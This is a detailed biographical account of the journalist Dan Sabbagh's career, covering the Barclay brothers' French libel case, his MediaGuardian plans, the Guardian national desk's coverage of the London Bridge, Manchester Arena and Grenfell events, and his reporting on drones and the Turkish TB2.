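# Dan Sabbagh: career of the Guardian's defence and security editor

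## Sabbagh's posts and the records of them

Dan Sabbagh (born 1971) is a British journalist who has been the Guardian's defence and security editor since about the start of 2019. He started out writing about technology and business, then covered the media industry for the Times for about five years. He joined the Guardian in November 2010 and has also been its head of media and technology, national news editor and associate editor.

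The public record of these moves consists mostly of appointment notices and short profiles. These are good evidence for his titles and fairly good evidence for dates, although several dates conflict. They are poor evidence of how well he did each job or how influential his work was, because such notices usually come from his employers or from trade reporters working from an employer's press release.

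### From trade magazine to national newspaper

Sabbagh's earliest known jobs were as a senior reporter at Computing, a trade magazine for the information technology industry, and as a City reporter at the Daily Telegraph, covering companies, banks and financial markets. An undated profile on the website TV Newsroom places both jobs before his time at the Times but gives no years for either. Computing is more likely to have come first, since reporters more often move from the trade press to a national paper than the other way.

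At the Times he was telecoms correspondent and then, from 2004, media editor. The post included covering rival papers and their owners. While he held it, the Barclay brothers, who owned the Telegraph, brought a libel case against him in France. After leaving the Times he founded Beehive City, a media news and entertainment website, with two former colleagues, Adam Sherwin and Tim Glanfield. He joined the Guardian on 1 November 2010, according to *Former Times media editor Dan Sabbagh joins The Guardian* (2010), published that day by Press Gazette, the trade publication for British journalists. He first ran the paper's media and technology coverage, including the MediaGuardian website.

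In January 2013 the Guardian named Sabbagh national news editor, in charge of the desk that assigns, checks and publishes news from the United Kingdom. He ran the desk through the 2014 Scottish independence referendum, the 2015 general election, the 2016 European Union referendum and the 2017 general election.

Reports about people in similar posts give some idea of how large the job was. When the Guardian made Dan Roberts its national editor, The Media Leader's *Dan Roberts named as The Guardian's national editor* said his duties included overseeing the general and specialist news editors. By the end of the decade the paper was using the title head of national news. *Guardian appoints former Times news chief as head of national news* (Tobitt, 2020) reported that Fay Schlesinger, who took that job in 2020, managed the national newsdesk, the UK politics team and a network of regional and specialist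 reporters. She answered to the executive editor of news. The Guardian reorganised these posts more than once, so Sabbagh's responsibilities may not have matched either description exactly, and it is unclear whether he managed the politics team.

The job can lead to the top of the paper. Owen Gibson went from head of national news to deputy editor, and Tobitt (2019) covered his appointment in *Guardian's Owen Gibson named new deputy editor in editorial shake-up*. Sabbagh went back to reporting. In 2017 he became an associate editor, a senior title, and covered politics from Westminster, where he followed the Brexit negotiations and the fight over them in parliament.

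A defence and security editor, Sabbagh's present title, is a newspaper's lead reporter on the armed forces, wars, the intelligence agencies and related policy, and mostly writes, whereas a national news editor manages other journalists and the flow of their stories. The announcement of his appointment as defence and security editor is the fullest single account of his Guardian career. InPublishing, a trade magazine for publishers, carried it at length in *Guardian announces new editorial appointments*.

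| Post | Employer | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior reporter | Computing | before 2004 | TV Newsroom |
| City reporter | Daily Telegraph | before 2004 | TV Newsroom |
| Telecoms correspondent | The Times | until 2004 | TV Newsroom |
| Media editor | The Times | 2004 to late 2009 or January 2010 | TV Newsroom; Press Gazette |
| Co-founder | Beehive City | 2010 | Press Gazette |
| Head of media and technology | The Guardian | November 2010 to 2013 | Press Gazette; InPublishing |
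| National news editor | The Guardian | 2013 to 2017 | InPublishing |
| Associate editor | The Guardian | 2017 to about January 2019 | InPublishing |
| Defence and security editor | The Guardian | about January 2019 to present | InPublishing |

### The defence appointment

Guardian News & Media, the Guardian's publisher, announced Sabbagh's move at the same time as Jessica Elgot's promotion from political correspondent to chief political correspondent. Katharine Viner, the editor-in-chief, called Sabbagh "a very talented journalist with a wealth of experience" and said it was "fantastic" that he would lead the coverage at a time of "global and political instability". Sabbagh called the role "important and complex" and paid tribute to "several illustrious predecessors", without naming them.

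Such statements are a professional courtesy and reveal little. Viner mentioned none of Sabbagh's stories, and neither of them described a plan for the beat. Viner was a little more specific about Elgot, crediting her reporting with a key part in the paper's political coverage. The career summary in the same announcement is more informative. It lists media and technology, national news and Westminster, but no earlier post in defence. Sabbagh came to the subject as an experienced reporter and news manager, and nothing in his job titles indicates that he had specialised in it before.

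Newsworks, the marketing body for British national newspapers, published almost the same text about the appointment as the Guardian, and Press Gazette ran a shorter report with the same quotations. All three derive from one press release, so they all repeat the Guardian's own account of his previous titles and dates. The Guardian is in a good position to know those facts, but the other two would very likely have copied any error it made.

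The best recent evidence that Sabbagh still has the job is his published work. A page in an online directory of journalists, *Dan Sabbagh*, lists Guardian articles up to August 2026, including an analysis of a drone bomb found at Leipzig airport and a piece on whether the Royal Navy could turn back small boats in the Channel. The directory compiles the list from public sources and doesn't give his job title. Of the 38 most recent entries, 11 are live blogs, which often have several contributors, and another is a feature about a documentary on the American broadcaster Amy Goodman, which appears to be by someone else. Most of the rest are about Ukraine, Iran, Nato and British military spending, subjects a defence and security editor would cover, so he was probably still in post in the summer of 2026.

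Profiles are less reliable on this point because nobody has to update them. TV Newsroom still lists Sabbagh as an associate editor who specialises in the media industry, which combines his third Guardian title with the subject he covered in his first post there.

### Conflicting dates

The records conflict most seriously over when Sabbagh started the defence job. One date in circulation is January 2018, which is hard to reconcile with his covering politics at Westminster throughout that year. The Guardian's announcement described him as "most recently associate editor, based in Westminster", and Press Gazette reported that he was moving from that role. He must therefore have started the defence job after his time in Westminster, or at the very end of it.

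The January 2018 date probably has the right month but the wrong year. January 2019 is an estimate, but it would leave room for a full year at Westminster and fits the order of posts that the Guardian gave. The Guardian could have made the appointment in January 2018 for Sabbagh to start a year later, but nothing in the announcement suggests this, and newspapers seldom fill a reporting job twelve months ahead. The announcement's references to political turbulence could fit either date, since British politics was turbulent in both winters.

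The records also differ slightly on his departure from the Times. The Independent's *The feral beast* (2009), a diary column, reported on 22 November 2009 that he was "moving on" as media editor, perhaps to another job on the same paper. The column was repeating newsroom gossip, so its account of the reasons deserves little weight, but it shows that people in the business were already discussing his exit. Five days later the Guardian's media diary published a farewell to him. TV Newsroom also dates his resignation to 2009.

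However, Press Gazette reported in November 2010 that he had resigned "in January this year". *Media Guardian retreats from B2B territory* (Ponsford, 2010), which Press Gazette published the same day, repeated the month but is hardly independent confirmation. Both versions could be right if Sabbagh gave notice in late November 2009 and worked until January. That would be ordinary for a senior journalist and would explain why the farewells came first. Late 2009 is the better date for his decision to leave, because the diary items appeared at the time and the trade reports came just over eleven months later. January 2010 may be the better date for the end of his employment. Either date is compatible with the five years as media editor that Press Gazette credited to him.

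The Guardian gave the dates of Sabbagh's time on the national news desk as 2013 to 2017. Press Gazette described this as four years, though counting each calendar year gives five. The Guardian announced his appointment on 18 January 2013, and he was still running the desk at the general election of June 2017. Assuming he took over soon after the announcement, he did the job for well over four years but slightly less than five.

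### Political roles

Sabbagh was also a Labour councillor for Vassall ward in the London Borough of Lambeth from August 1999 to May 2006, according to biographical listings that cite the council's results for the 2002 election. London boroughs held no regular elections in 1999, so he presumably first won the seat at a by-election. His time on the council overlapped for about two years with his job as media editor of the Times.

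In 2010, between his jobs at the Times and the Guardian, Sabbagh was media adviser to Oona King, a former Labour MP seeking the party's nomination for mayor of London. The Evening Standard called him King's "right hand man" in a headline that June. King lost to Ken Livingstone, the former mayor. Hoscik (2010) called the result "hardly a surprise" in *Thoughts on Labour's Mayoral selection*. Sabbagh started at the Guardian less than six weeks after King's defeat.

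## Media and technology journalism at the Times, Beehive City and the Guardian

Before 2013 Sabbagh wrote mostly about companies, first in computing and finance and then, at the Times, in telecoms and the media. Telecoms and media overlapped considerably by the mid-2000s, when phone companies were starting to sell television and newspapers were moving online. The media beat is more awkward than the others because the reporter's own employer competes with many of the companies he covers. Sabbagh's best-documented story at the Times concerned the owners of a rival newspaper, who took him to court over it.

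### The Barclay libel case

In November 2004 the Times ran a critical series about the business interests of David and Frederick Barclay, twin brothers who had recently bought the Telegraph newspapers. In an article headlined "Twins who swoop on owners in distress", the paper suggested that the brothers took advantage of owners in trouble to buy businesses "on the cheap".

The Barclays denied this, maintaining that all 14 of their acquisitions since 1981 had been either public companies or businesses bought in open competition. This is a better defence against the charge of buying cheaply than against the charge of buying from people in difficulty. Rival bidders tend to push up the price, but an owner who is desperate to sell can still hold an auction.

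The Barclay twins also objected to the Times's motives. *Times editor blasts Barclays for suing in French courts* (Ponsford, 2005) quoted an unnamed source close to them, who called the series "an orchestrated attack" meant to discredit them as the Telegraph's new owners. The Times did have a commercial interest in embarrassing a direct competitor, but a change of owner at a big national newspaper group was an obvious subject for any media editor, and the rivalry has no bearing on whether the article was accurate.

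After the Times refused to publish a correction or clarification, the brothers went to court in France. At 5pm on Tuesday 19 April 2005, a British police officer delivered to the Times a French summons naming Sabbagh and his editor, Robert Thomson. The marketing information company WARC, in a mocking account, identified the officer as a Scotland Yard detective.

The summons was for criminal libel. In Britain libel is normally a civil matter, and a newspaper that loses pays damages. In France defamation is also a crime, so a journalist who loses can be convicted. The maximum fine was €12,196, then about £8,400, according to *Times in French libel battle*, a notice from 5RB, a London barristers' chambers that specialises in media law. Ponsford's first report raised the possibility of prison, though media lawyers thought a small fine much more likely. Press Gazette later expected a fine of no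 more than a few thousand euros and said the two men could also get a criminal record. The record was probably the bigger worry for a journalist, since his employer would presumably pay the fine.

Thomson objected mainly to the choice of country. The Times sold around 3,500 copies a day in France and more than 600,000 in the United Kingdom, and he thought it "more than a little odd" to argue in French about the meaning of an English article. He said the Barclays could have written to the paper, complained to the Press Complaints Commission, or sued in Britain, where the libel laws were already among the world's toughest. He found it especially strange for newspaper owners to bring such a case, since it might encourage more vexatious people to sue the press, and he expected the Telegraph's journalists to regret the precedent. Mark Stephens, a media lawyer, told Ponsford that the case might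 start a new form of "libel tourism", in which claimants sue in whichever country favours them.

According to 5RB's *Trial date set in Barclays v Times*, the Barclays' spokesman gave two reasons for suing in France. The brothers lived in Monte Carlo, which he described as under French legal jurisdiction, and Sir David was too ill to attend a long hearing. The first reason is weak because Monaco is a sovereign state with its own courts. The second is more plausible because, as Martin Stabe noted in Press Gazette on the eve of the trial, such cases in France normally took no more than a day.

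Stabe also mentioned the French right of reply, the *droit de réponse*, which allows a person to make a newspaper print their reply to an article. This probably explains the choice of France better than the brothers' address does. The Times had refused their request for a correction, and Press Gazette reported their complaint that they had not had an adequate chance to respond. An English libel claim was mainly a way to get damages, which two very rich men hardly needed. Thomson had suggested a letter to the Times, but the paper could have declined to print it.

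The Barclays had also used the French courts against a British journalist in the 1990s, when they sued John Sweeney of the Observer over remarks on BBC Radio Guernsey. The Independent reported that an appeal court in Rennes found that Sweeney had acted in bad faith and ordered him to pay £2,200, but cleared the BBC and its director-general. The paper also reported that the BBC and Sweeney later settled the French and British actions together, with an apology in the High Court in London and a payment of just under £15,000 to the brothers' favourite charity. Thomson and Stephens therefore overstated how new the tactic was, although suing a national newspaper with a few thousand French sales did differ from suing over a broadcast by a radio station a short distance off the French coast.

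The court held a preliminary hearing in June 2005 and set the trial for 9 February 2006. The Barclays paid the €2,000 deposit required to keep the case going. The Times drew its defence team from the in-house lawyers of its parent company, News International, and the Paris office of the law firm Clifford Chance.

One detail in 5RB's account of the trial might have helped the Barclays. Later British editions of the Times changed "distress" in the headline to "difficulty", but the edition sold in France kept "distress". The paper is unlikely to have made the change to save space, because "difficulty" is longer, so someone there may have thought "distress" was too strong. That person was not necessarily Sabbagh, since reporters seldom write their own headlines, but the Barclays were also complaining about the claims in the article itself.

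In late March 2006 a French judge ruled that the Barclay brothers could sue in France but refused them a right of reply. Ponsford (2006), in *Suit alors! Barclays hoist by their own petard*, said the refusal rested on a technicality. The judge rejected Thomson's main objection, but also denied the brothers what was probably the most useful thing they could have won.

By then Jim Carr, the estranged father of the comedian Jimmy Carr, had used the same tactic against one of the Barclays' own newspapers, the Sunday Telegraph. He had complained about an interview in the paper and asked for £10,000 and an apology. His lawyers wrote on 7 February and got no answer. On 20 February they wrote again, mentioned the case against the Times and threatened to sue in France. Within days the paper agreed to apologise and pay £12,000, more than the maximum French fine. Ponsford took this as support for Thomson's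 warning, and the timing suggests that the threat worked. But this was only one settlement, and Carr said the article had got basic facts about his family wrong, so the Sunday Telegraph might have paid anyway.

The Barclays dropped their action, and the Times published a statement in February 2007. The Guardian reported the end of the case on 9 February, a year after the date set for the trial. A withdrawal with a published statement usually points to a negotiated settlement. The French ruling of March 2006 had dealt with the brothers' right to sue and their right of reply, so the case is poor evidence of whether the article was accurate. The case doesn't seem to have harmed Sabbagh at the Times, where he remained media editor for more than two years after it ended.

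### Beehive City

After the Times, Sabbagh started the website Beehive City with Adam Sherwin and Tim Glanfield. It carried news and comment on music, television, publishing and other media. On the day he joined the Guardian that November, he announced on the site that it had passed 300,000 unique users a month and published a graph of its growth.

The figure of 300,000 unique users was Sabbagh's own, and Press Gazette repeated it without citing an independent audit. Unique users can also overstate an audience, because websites usually count browsers or devices, so one person with a phone and an office computer may count twice. Someone who leaves after one headline also counts as much as a daily reader. Even so, 300,000 would have been a large number for a site less than a year old with three founders.

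Sabbagh thought established media businesses should be "a little bit scared" of the graph. He argued that a new media news site took very little time to create and that the only initial barrier was getting listed on Google News. Once a site was listed, he found that readers were "not fussy", barely distinguished newspapers from other news sites and followed whichever links interested them.

He was probably right that starting a site had become cheap, but he understated what the founders brought to this one. They came from a national newspaper, where Sabbagh had led the media coverage, so they would have had contacts and a reputation that most people starting a blog lack. If readers barely notice where they are reading, as the argument assumes, a new site can lose them as quickly as it gains them, and it depends heavily on Google to keep sending them. Advertisers may not pay much for such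 visitors. Traffic alone doesn't show whether Beehive City could have supported three journalists, and Sabbagh left it for a salaried job at a newspaper within the year. He said the site would continue in part, through an "arm's length partnership" with the Guardian.

### The plan for MediaGuardian

At the Guardian, Sabbagh applied much the same view of readers. Under Steve Busfield, an earlier head, the media and technology team had been responsible for the MediaGuardian website and its Monday print supplement, the Guardian's technology section in print and online, and media coverage in the Observer, its Sunday sister paper, according to Press Gazette's *Guardian reveals new cross-platform sport, environment, production and media teams*. Sabbagh probably took over a similar remit, unless the paper had reorganised the work by 2010.

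For about ten years MediaGuardian had covered much of the same ground as trade titles such as Press Gazette, Broadcast and Media Week. On his first day, Sabbagh told Ponsford that where the Guardian competed with the trade press, "we want to back out of it". MediaGuardian would link to those titles' stories and become "more like a media portal", where readers could find all the media news they wanted, whoever had written it. It also planned to carry work by independent bloggers who wanted to join it. Its own reporters would concentrate on the bigger stories in media and technology.

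Sabbagh explained the plan by saying that there were plenty of interesting details below the big stories that the Guardian could not report "because we don't have the people". Ponsford noted that MediaGuardian, like other titles in the field, had lost editorial staff over the previous couple of years. The plan was therefore partly a way of coping with cuts, although Sabbagh also presented it as a recognition that the web was far bigger than anything one newspaper could produce.

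The plan follows fairly directly from what he had written about Beehive City. If readers will follow a good link to any site, a newspaper can choose links well and save its reporters for stories that nobody else has. However, specialist reporters often find large stories while working on small ones, and a team that gives up routine coverage of appointments, circulation figures and minor deals may hear less from the people involved in them. Some readers who get used to following a portal's links for detail may also start going directly to the trade titles.

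Ponsford called the change a "retreat". He was writing for one of the titles that stood to gain links and face weaker competition as a result, but Sabbagh's own words support the description. Some of the plan was already under way when Sabbagh arrived. MediaGuardian had started putting links to rival sites on its homepage in the preceding weeks, and the Guardian's environment website already carried material from partner sites and independent bloggers. The wider portal and the network of media bloggers were still only plans in November 2010, and it is unclear how far the Guardian developed them before Sabbagh moved to the national news desk in 2013.

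### Phone hacking and the Leveson inquiry

The biggest media story of his time in the post was phone hacking, the interception of people's voicemail messages by journalists and private investigators. Gavett (2012), in *Nick Davies*, an interview for the American broadcaster PBS, credits the Guardian reporter Nick Davies with breaking the story. Davies published his first article on hacking at the News of the World in July 2009, after following up a police officer's tip that there were thousands of victims. Sabbagh was then still media editor of the Times, which belonged to the same company as the News of the World.

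Sabbagh had been at the Guardian for about eight months when, in July 2011, Davies revealed that News of the World journalists had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a missing girl who was later found dead. The revelation caused a national scandal. The News of the World closed within days, and the government set up a public inquiry into the conduct of the press, led by a judge, Brian Leveson, who published his main report in November 2012. Sabbagh was head of media and technology during the worst of the scandal and all of the inquiry's public hearings.

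As head of the team he would have had some responsibility for how the Guardian covered the scandal's effects on the newspaper industry, but his title doesn't show which articles he commissioned, edited or wrote. He had worked at News International, and its lawyers had defended him in Paris. That experience would have been useful in covering the company, but it also gave readers a reason to want to know about his past there. The scandal also fitted the plan he had described to Ponsford, which was to save his reporters for large stories.

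## Running the Guardian's national news desk

The fullest account of Sabbagh's work as national news editor is his own essay about leaving the job, *Editing news is intense, thrilling and ultimately exhausting*. It mentions the Grenfell Tower fire of 14 June 2017, so he must have finished it after that date. He left the job the same year, so he most likely finished the essay that summer or autumn.

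Sabbagh was well placed to describe the desk's routine and had no obvious reason to misreport people's hours or how they divided the work. His view of the desk's decisions deserves more caution, because he made many of them and was staying at the paper. He cited the Manchester Arena bombing, the London Bridge attack and the Grenfell fire as examples of times when decisions were made with little information. News Sniffer, a website that saves each version of online news stories, has copies of the Guardian's coverage of all three. These copies are a useful check on his account because they preserve wording that the paper later changed.

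### A day on the desk

The first editor came in at 7am and needed a plan for the day's news by an 8.45am meeting. The desk had about eight people, who directed some 50 reporters and handled perhaps 30 stories a day. The last editor left after 1am, and colleagues in Sydney covered the rest of the night during their ordinary working day, since 1am in London is 10am in Sydney in the British summer.

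The London day lasted 18 hours, too long for one shift, so the eight editors can't all have been on the desk at once. The reporters were fairly stretched too. If 50 people each work five days a week, about 36 are on duty on an average day, before allowing for holidays and illness, and 30 stories would occupy most of them. Whenever the desk released a reporter for a long investigation, the others had more daily news to cover. Sabbagh's figures are round, and a count of bylines over an ordinary week would better measure the desk's output.

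### Breaking news

According to Sabbagh, the desk used to get an article online within 15 minutes of the news, but later it published a single paragraph within moments and reporters then extended it. He had argued at Beehive City that readers follow whichever link interests them. If he was right, a paper that takes 15 minutes over a big story will lose many of them to a faster rival. But publishing within moments means an editor must decide what the paragraph should claim when the desk may have one source and nobody at the scene.

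On the night of Saturday 3 June 2017, three men drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and then stabbed people around Borough Market. The Guardian's live blog, *London attacks* (2017), began at 11.03pm with two sentences on the bridge's closure, witness accounts of a van hitting pedestrians, and reports of casualties. The same two sentences, with the same word missing, open the earliest saved version of the Guardian's news story, *London Bridge closed after 'serious police incident'* (2017), so somebody evidently wrote them in a hurry and the desk used them in both places. The news story had already grown to nine short paragraphs by the time News Sniffer first saved it. The next saved version had a longer witness account and reports from two more places.

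The copies show much the same method that Sabbagh describes, but they are weaker evidence of its speed. A later summary, The Guardian's *London terror attack* (2017), put the van attack at about 9.58pm, an hour before the blog's first post. The desk wasn't necessarily slow, since the news took time to reach it and the news story may have gone up before the blog. News Sniffer seems to have checked the pages about every 35 minutes that night, so it could easily have missed an earlier one-paragraph version of the story. For the same reason, its counts of 29 changes to the story and 55 to the blog are minimums.

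Other newsrooms worked similarly. The first saved version of the BBC's *Deaths confirmed after Manchester Arena blast reports* opened with police responding to a "serious incident" and witnesses hearing a "huge bang". The next version, 35 minutes later, had a new headline reporting deaths. Sabbagh was therefore probably describing a change across the news business that his desk had to match, rather than one he had invented.

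For most of the first hour of its London Bridge coverage, the Guardian depended on other organisations' journalists. It quoted a BBC reporter who had been on the bridge and a Spectator journalist who had crossed it in a taxi, and it described footage from a reporter for Fairfax Media, an Australian newspaper group. At 11.56pm it published interviews by one of its own journalists, Kate Lyon. Starting with a single paragraph let the desk publish before its reporters had anything to send, but it also meant the first account came almost entirely from people the desk could not question.

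The most visible mistake that night concerned Vauxhall, further up the Thames. At 11.50pm the Guardian correctly reported that police were also responding to an incident there. The blog's headline then grouped Vauxhall with London Bridge and Borough Market, first as "London incidents" and later as "London attacks". The Vauxhall incident was a stabbing unconnected with the attack, as the Guardian made clear in its later summary. The individual posts relied on the police, but the headline suggested a coordinated attack across a much larger part of the city. The headline was an editor's decision, though possibly not Sabbagh's, because it was a Saturday night and the page doesn't identify the editor on duty.

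The Manchester Arena bombing shows how a print deadline could force a decision sooner than the website did. A suicide bomber attacked the crowd leaving an Ariana Grande concert at about 10.30pm on Monday 22 May. At 1.18am the Guardian's live blog, *Manchester Arena* (2017), carried a police statement confirming 19 deaths. Sixteen minutes later it carried a picture of Tuesday's front page, with the words "Murder in Manchester". Police were treating the explosion as terrorism "until police know otherwise", and at 2.09am the Guardian was still telling blog readers that it was waiting for confirmation of an attack.

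The front page was right, although the prime minister, in a statement the blog carried at 2.18am, went no further than saying that police were treating the explosion as a terrorist attack. The editors had good reason to be bolder in print, because people would read the page at breakfast and nobody could update it. Even so, the same newsroom was applying two standards of proof. On the website it could wait, and it was open about what it didn't know. The arena's management placed the explosion outside the venue, while earlier reports had placed it in the foyer, so the blog gave both versions and warned that conflicting details were common so soon after such an event.

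The desk also had to decide whom to name. At 1.40am the Guardian said it was not publishing the names of children involved, but two later posts named 17-year-olds who were with a parent. The parents may have agreed, the desk may have meant the rule only for younger children, or tired staff may have made a mistake during the night.

The Grenfell fire started shortly before 1am, close to the time when the last London editor normally went home, so the Sydney office was probably important in the first few hours. Police confirmed six deaths late that morning and warned that the number would rise. It eventually reached 72. The late-morning headline on The Guardian's *London fire* (2017), another live blog, described six people as "confirmed dead". By mid-afternoon the Guardian had shortened this to "six dead", although the text below still warned of a higher toll. The shorter headline was less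 accurate, since by then everyone involved expected the true figure to be higher.

### Lines, rankings and themes

Sabbagh thought a news editor needed to work fast, but also to assign stories, agree the line with the writer, rank the news, and leave time for exclusives and for themes that reporters develop patiently. The line is the main point of a story and usually goes in its first sentence. Agreeing it early saves the reporter from writing the wrong article and lets the editor tell colleagues what is coming. But the reporter may then feel bound to deliver the promised story even if the facts turn out to be duller or more complicated, so the line has to stay open to change until the reporting is finished.

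Live blogs make it harder to rank news by importance because they order posts by time. On the night of the London Bridge attack, an offer of minicab rides got its own post, as did reports of stabbings. The Guardian responded by adding occasional summaries, at 12.12am for London Bridge and at 1.16am and 2.31am for Manchester. These took work and could fall behind. In the London Bridge summary, the Guardian described reports of gunfire as unconfirmed, although it had reported 26 minutes earlier that police said armed officers had fired shots at Borough Market. The summary may have referred only to gunfire on the bridge, but a reader new to the blog would not have known that.

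Of his three examples, Grenfell best tests what he wrote about themes, because the saved versions of the blog show the coverage moving from the fire itself to the reasons for it. At 11.09am the Guardian quoted Mike Penning, a Conservative MP and former fire minister, who said the tower's cladding had clearly spread the fire. Three minutes later Alan Travis added Home Office figures showing that the fire service in England had 6,802 fewer uniformed firefighters than five years before and was carrying out about a quarter fewer safety checks. At 11.28am Holly Watt reported on the minutes of a board meeting held the previous November by the organisation that managed the tower. The minutes confirmed that during the refurbishment residents had been advised to "stay put" in a fire.

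Reporters returned to the same questions in the afternoon. At 2.06pm the Guardian carried a Press Association interview with Judith Blakeman, a local councillor, who said that residents had raised fire safety for several years and that the managers had always reassured them. Josh Halliday then explained the advice to stay put, which dated from the 1950s and assumed that each flat would contain a fire for at least an hour, giving the fire brigade time to arrive. A former fire safety officer told him that refurbishment could make that assumption false by leaving gaps through which fire could spread. Halliday later quoted a second specialist, who thought the policy generally worked and that Grenfell might be a one-off.

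At 2.48pm the Guardian linked to a report in the trade journal Inside Housing, which had found from planning documents that the refurbishment involved temporarily removing barriers meant to stop fire spreading between floors. Sabbagh had planned to use the trade press in this way at MediaGuardian. By 3.13pm Damien Gayle had spoken to local people who pointed to the Grenfell Action Group, a residents' group whose blog had repeatedly warned of the danger.

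About 14 hours after the fire began, the Guardian's reporters had identified the cladding, the advice to residents and the managers' response to complaints as the main subjects to investigate. In 2019 the public inquiry's first report found that the cladding was the main reason the flames spread as they did, and criticised the fire brigade for keeping to the "stay put" advice too long. Cuts in firefighter numbers, which had seemed equally worth investigating that morning, played a much smaller part in its findings.

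The coverage also looks as if a desk assigned the stories. Nine Guardian journalists had posts under their names in the parts of the blog running from 11.05am to 11.56am and from 2.04pm to 3.28pm. Some were at the police cordon, while others were reading documents and statistics or calling fire specialists. Somebody presumably divided up these tasks, but experienced reporters often choose their own, and the blog doesn't show which ideas came from the desk. Emails between the editors and reporters that day, or the reporters' recollections, would be much better evidence of Sabbagh's part in the coverage.

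The coverage gives less support to the idea that themes need patience, because people working very quickly found this one within a day. Patience mattered more afterwards, when reporters had to follow the inquiry for years, but Sabbagh had left the desk by then. It might also have helped before the fire, since the residents' warnings were already public. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, had killed six people, and the inquest had criticised the inconsistent advice given to residents about whether to leave. A desk with more time for slow subjects could have connected the warnings to that fire, although one residents' blog is easy to miss when some 50 reporters are covering the whole country.

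### Back to reporting at Westminster

The title Sabbagh gave his essay ends with the word "exhausting". His next job, as an associate editor at Westminster, involved neither a newsdesk nor running the politics team. When he left, Press Gazette identified Heather Stewart as the political editor leading the Guardian's lobby team. Lobby journalists have passes to parliament and attend briefings by the prime minister's spokesman. Jessica Elgot, then a Guardian political correspondent, called the period the "most turbulent, exciting and unpredictable" in British politics in her lifetime.

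Brexit caused most of the turbulence. In July 2018 the prime minister, Theresa May, got her cabinet to agree a negotiating plan at Chequers, her country residence. Within three days David Davis, the Brexit secretary, and Boris Johnson, the foreign secretary, resigned over it. Her government and the European Union agreed a draft withdrawal treaty in November. In December she postponed the Commons vote on it because she expected to lose, and then survived a confidence vote by her own MPs.

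Sabbagh was now following one long story, where he had previously assigned 30 a day, and he had a different problem with sources. An editor has too few on the night of a terrorist attack, and most of them are bystanders with no reason to mislead. At Westminster a reporter has plenty, but many are politicians or advisers who want a particular version in the paper and won't let their names be used. The confidence vote, for example, needed letters from 48 Conservative MPs, and only Graham Brady, who chaired the party's backbench committee, knew how many had arrived. May's opponents suggested in November that they were about to reach the number, but it took them several more weeks. Reporters could count the MPs who had announced their letters, but for the rest they had to judge how far to believe people who had reason to make the rebellion look larger or smaller than it was.

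Sabbagh probably moved to defence around 15 January 2019, when MPs rejected the Brexit withdrawal agreement by 230 votes.

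## Reporting on drones, military robots and war

Sabbagh's best-known early investigation as defence and security editor was about a Turkish armed drone, and he has written about drones regularly since. He also covers British military spending, the intelligence agencies, Nato and several wars. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he has covered the war both from London and on reporting trips to Ukraine.

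The online directory page *Dan Sabbagh* lists his coverage from summer 2026, including the Nato summit in Ankara, Iran's missile attacks on American bases in the Gulf and the cost of Britain's new nuclear submarines. He also covered a reprimand to MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, for misleading the courts about a violent informant. Brian Leveson, the watchdog who issued the reprimand, had conducted his inquiry into the press while Sabbagh was running the Guardian's media coverage.

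Many of the figures in this reporting come from people with a stake in them. In a July 2026 entry, the Ukrainian arms company Fire Point says it has 83 factories and 6,000 employees, which a visiting reporter could hardly check. An August entry includes Russia's claim to have intercepted 1,478 Ukrainian drones in one wave of attacks and experts' warning that such figures may be too high.

### Types of drone

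Weapons called "drones" vary widely in how much they leave to a human operator. A large armed drone, such as the Turkish one Sabbagh investigated, is an aircraft that fires missiles and flies home. Its operators sit at a ground station, watch the video and decide what to attack. An FPV ("first person view") drone is much smaller. Its pilot steers it using the view from its camera, usually straight into the target, where it explodes. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

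Many FPV drones now have software that falls between remote control and full autonomy. The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet, describes "last-mile targeting", in which the pilot clicks on an object on the screen, such as a soldier or a bunker, while the video link still works. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone keeps flying towards that object. The pilot has picked the target but can no longer call off the attack. The equipment is cheap, and one Ukrainian company makes a vision module for about $70.

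Official labels are a poor guide to how autonomous a system is. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the American military defines autonomy as the ability to accomplish goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. It also notes that Ukraine's armed forces use "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, so a Ukrainian "autonomous system" may have a pilot steering it throughout.

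CSIS found no truly autonomous systems on the battlefield in Ukraine, but that finding is out of date. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 with drones that their operators could no longer control. Software trained to recognise fuel canisters guided them towards a petrol station. One went off course and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing them. Moffett calls this the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians, though he says the civilians were not the target. The Russians who launched the drones had chosen a type of object to attack and left the software to find one.

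### The Turkish drone investigation

On 27 November 2019 Sabbagh and Bethan McKernan, then the Guardian's correspondent in Turkey, reported that a factory near Brighton had helped Turkey to arm the Bayraktar TB2. The TB2, made by the Turkish company Baykar, is a remotely flown drone that can stay in the air for 24 hours and carry 150kg. Much of the flying is automatic. Daily Sabah's *Turkish drone maker Baykar dismisses report it owes success to UK technology* (2019) describes its taxiing, take-off, cruising and landing as "fully autonomous". Those functions get the aircraft to and from the battlefield but don't make it an autonomous weapon.

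The factory belonged to EDO MBM Technology, and the part was its Hornet missile rack. A rack holds a small bomb or missile under the wing and has to release it so that it clears the aircraft and heads for its target. The rack also has to be light, because its weight counts towards the aircraft's 150kg payload limit.

Duvar English's *Turkish drone maker denies using UK technology*, from a Turkish news site, summarises the Guardian's case. Turkey had long wanted armed drones to use against the Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, an armed Kurdish group. It tried to buy Predator drones from the United States, but Congress would not approve the sale, so Turkey set out to build its own. EDO MBM had an American owner, L3 Harris, but its factory was in England and came under British export rules. It could therefore legally supply a part for Turkey's drone even though Congress had blocked the sale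 of American ones. The reporters were describing a gap in arms control and did not accuse the factory of breaking the law.

Their evidence that EDO supplied the rack came from several documents. EDO had filed patents on the Hornet in the United Kingdom in 2014 and in the European Union and Turkey a year later. The Turkish filing suggests that the company saw a customer or a competitor there, but companies often file patents in countries where they never sell anything. A May 2016 article from Jane's, a specialist defence publisher, is much better evidence. It reported that Baykar had received the Hornet at the crucial first stage of the drone's development. Jane's published this more than three years before the controversy and had no obvious reason to embarrass either company, though it may have relied on what the rack's makers told it.

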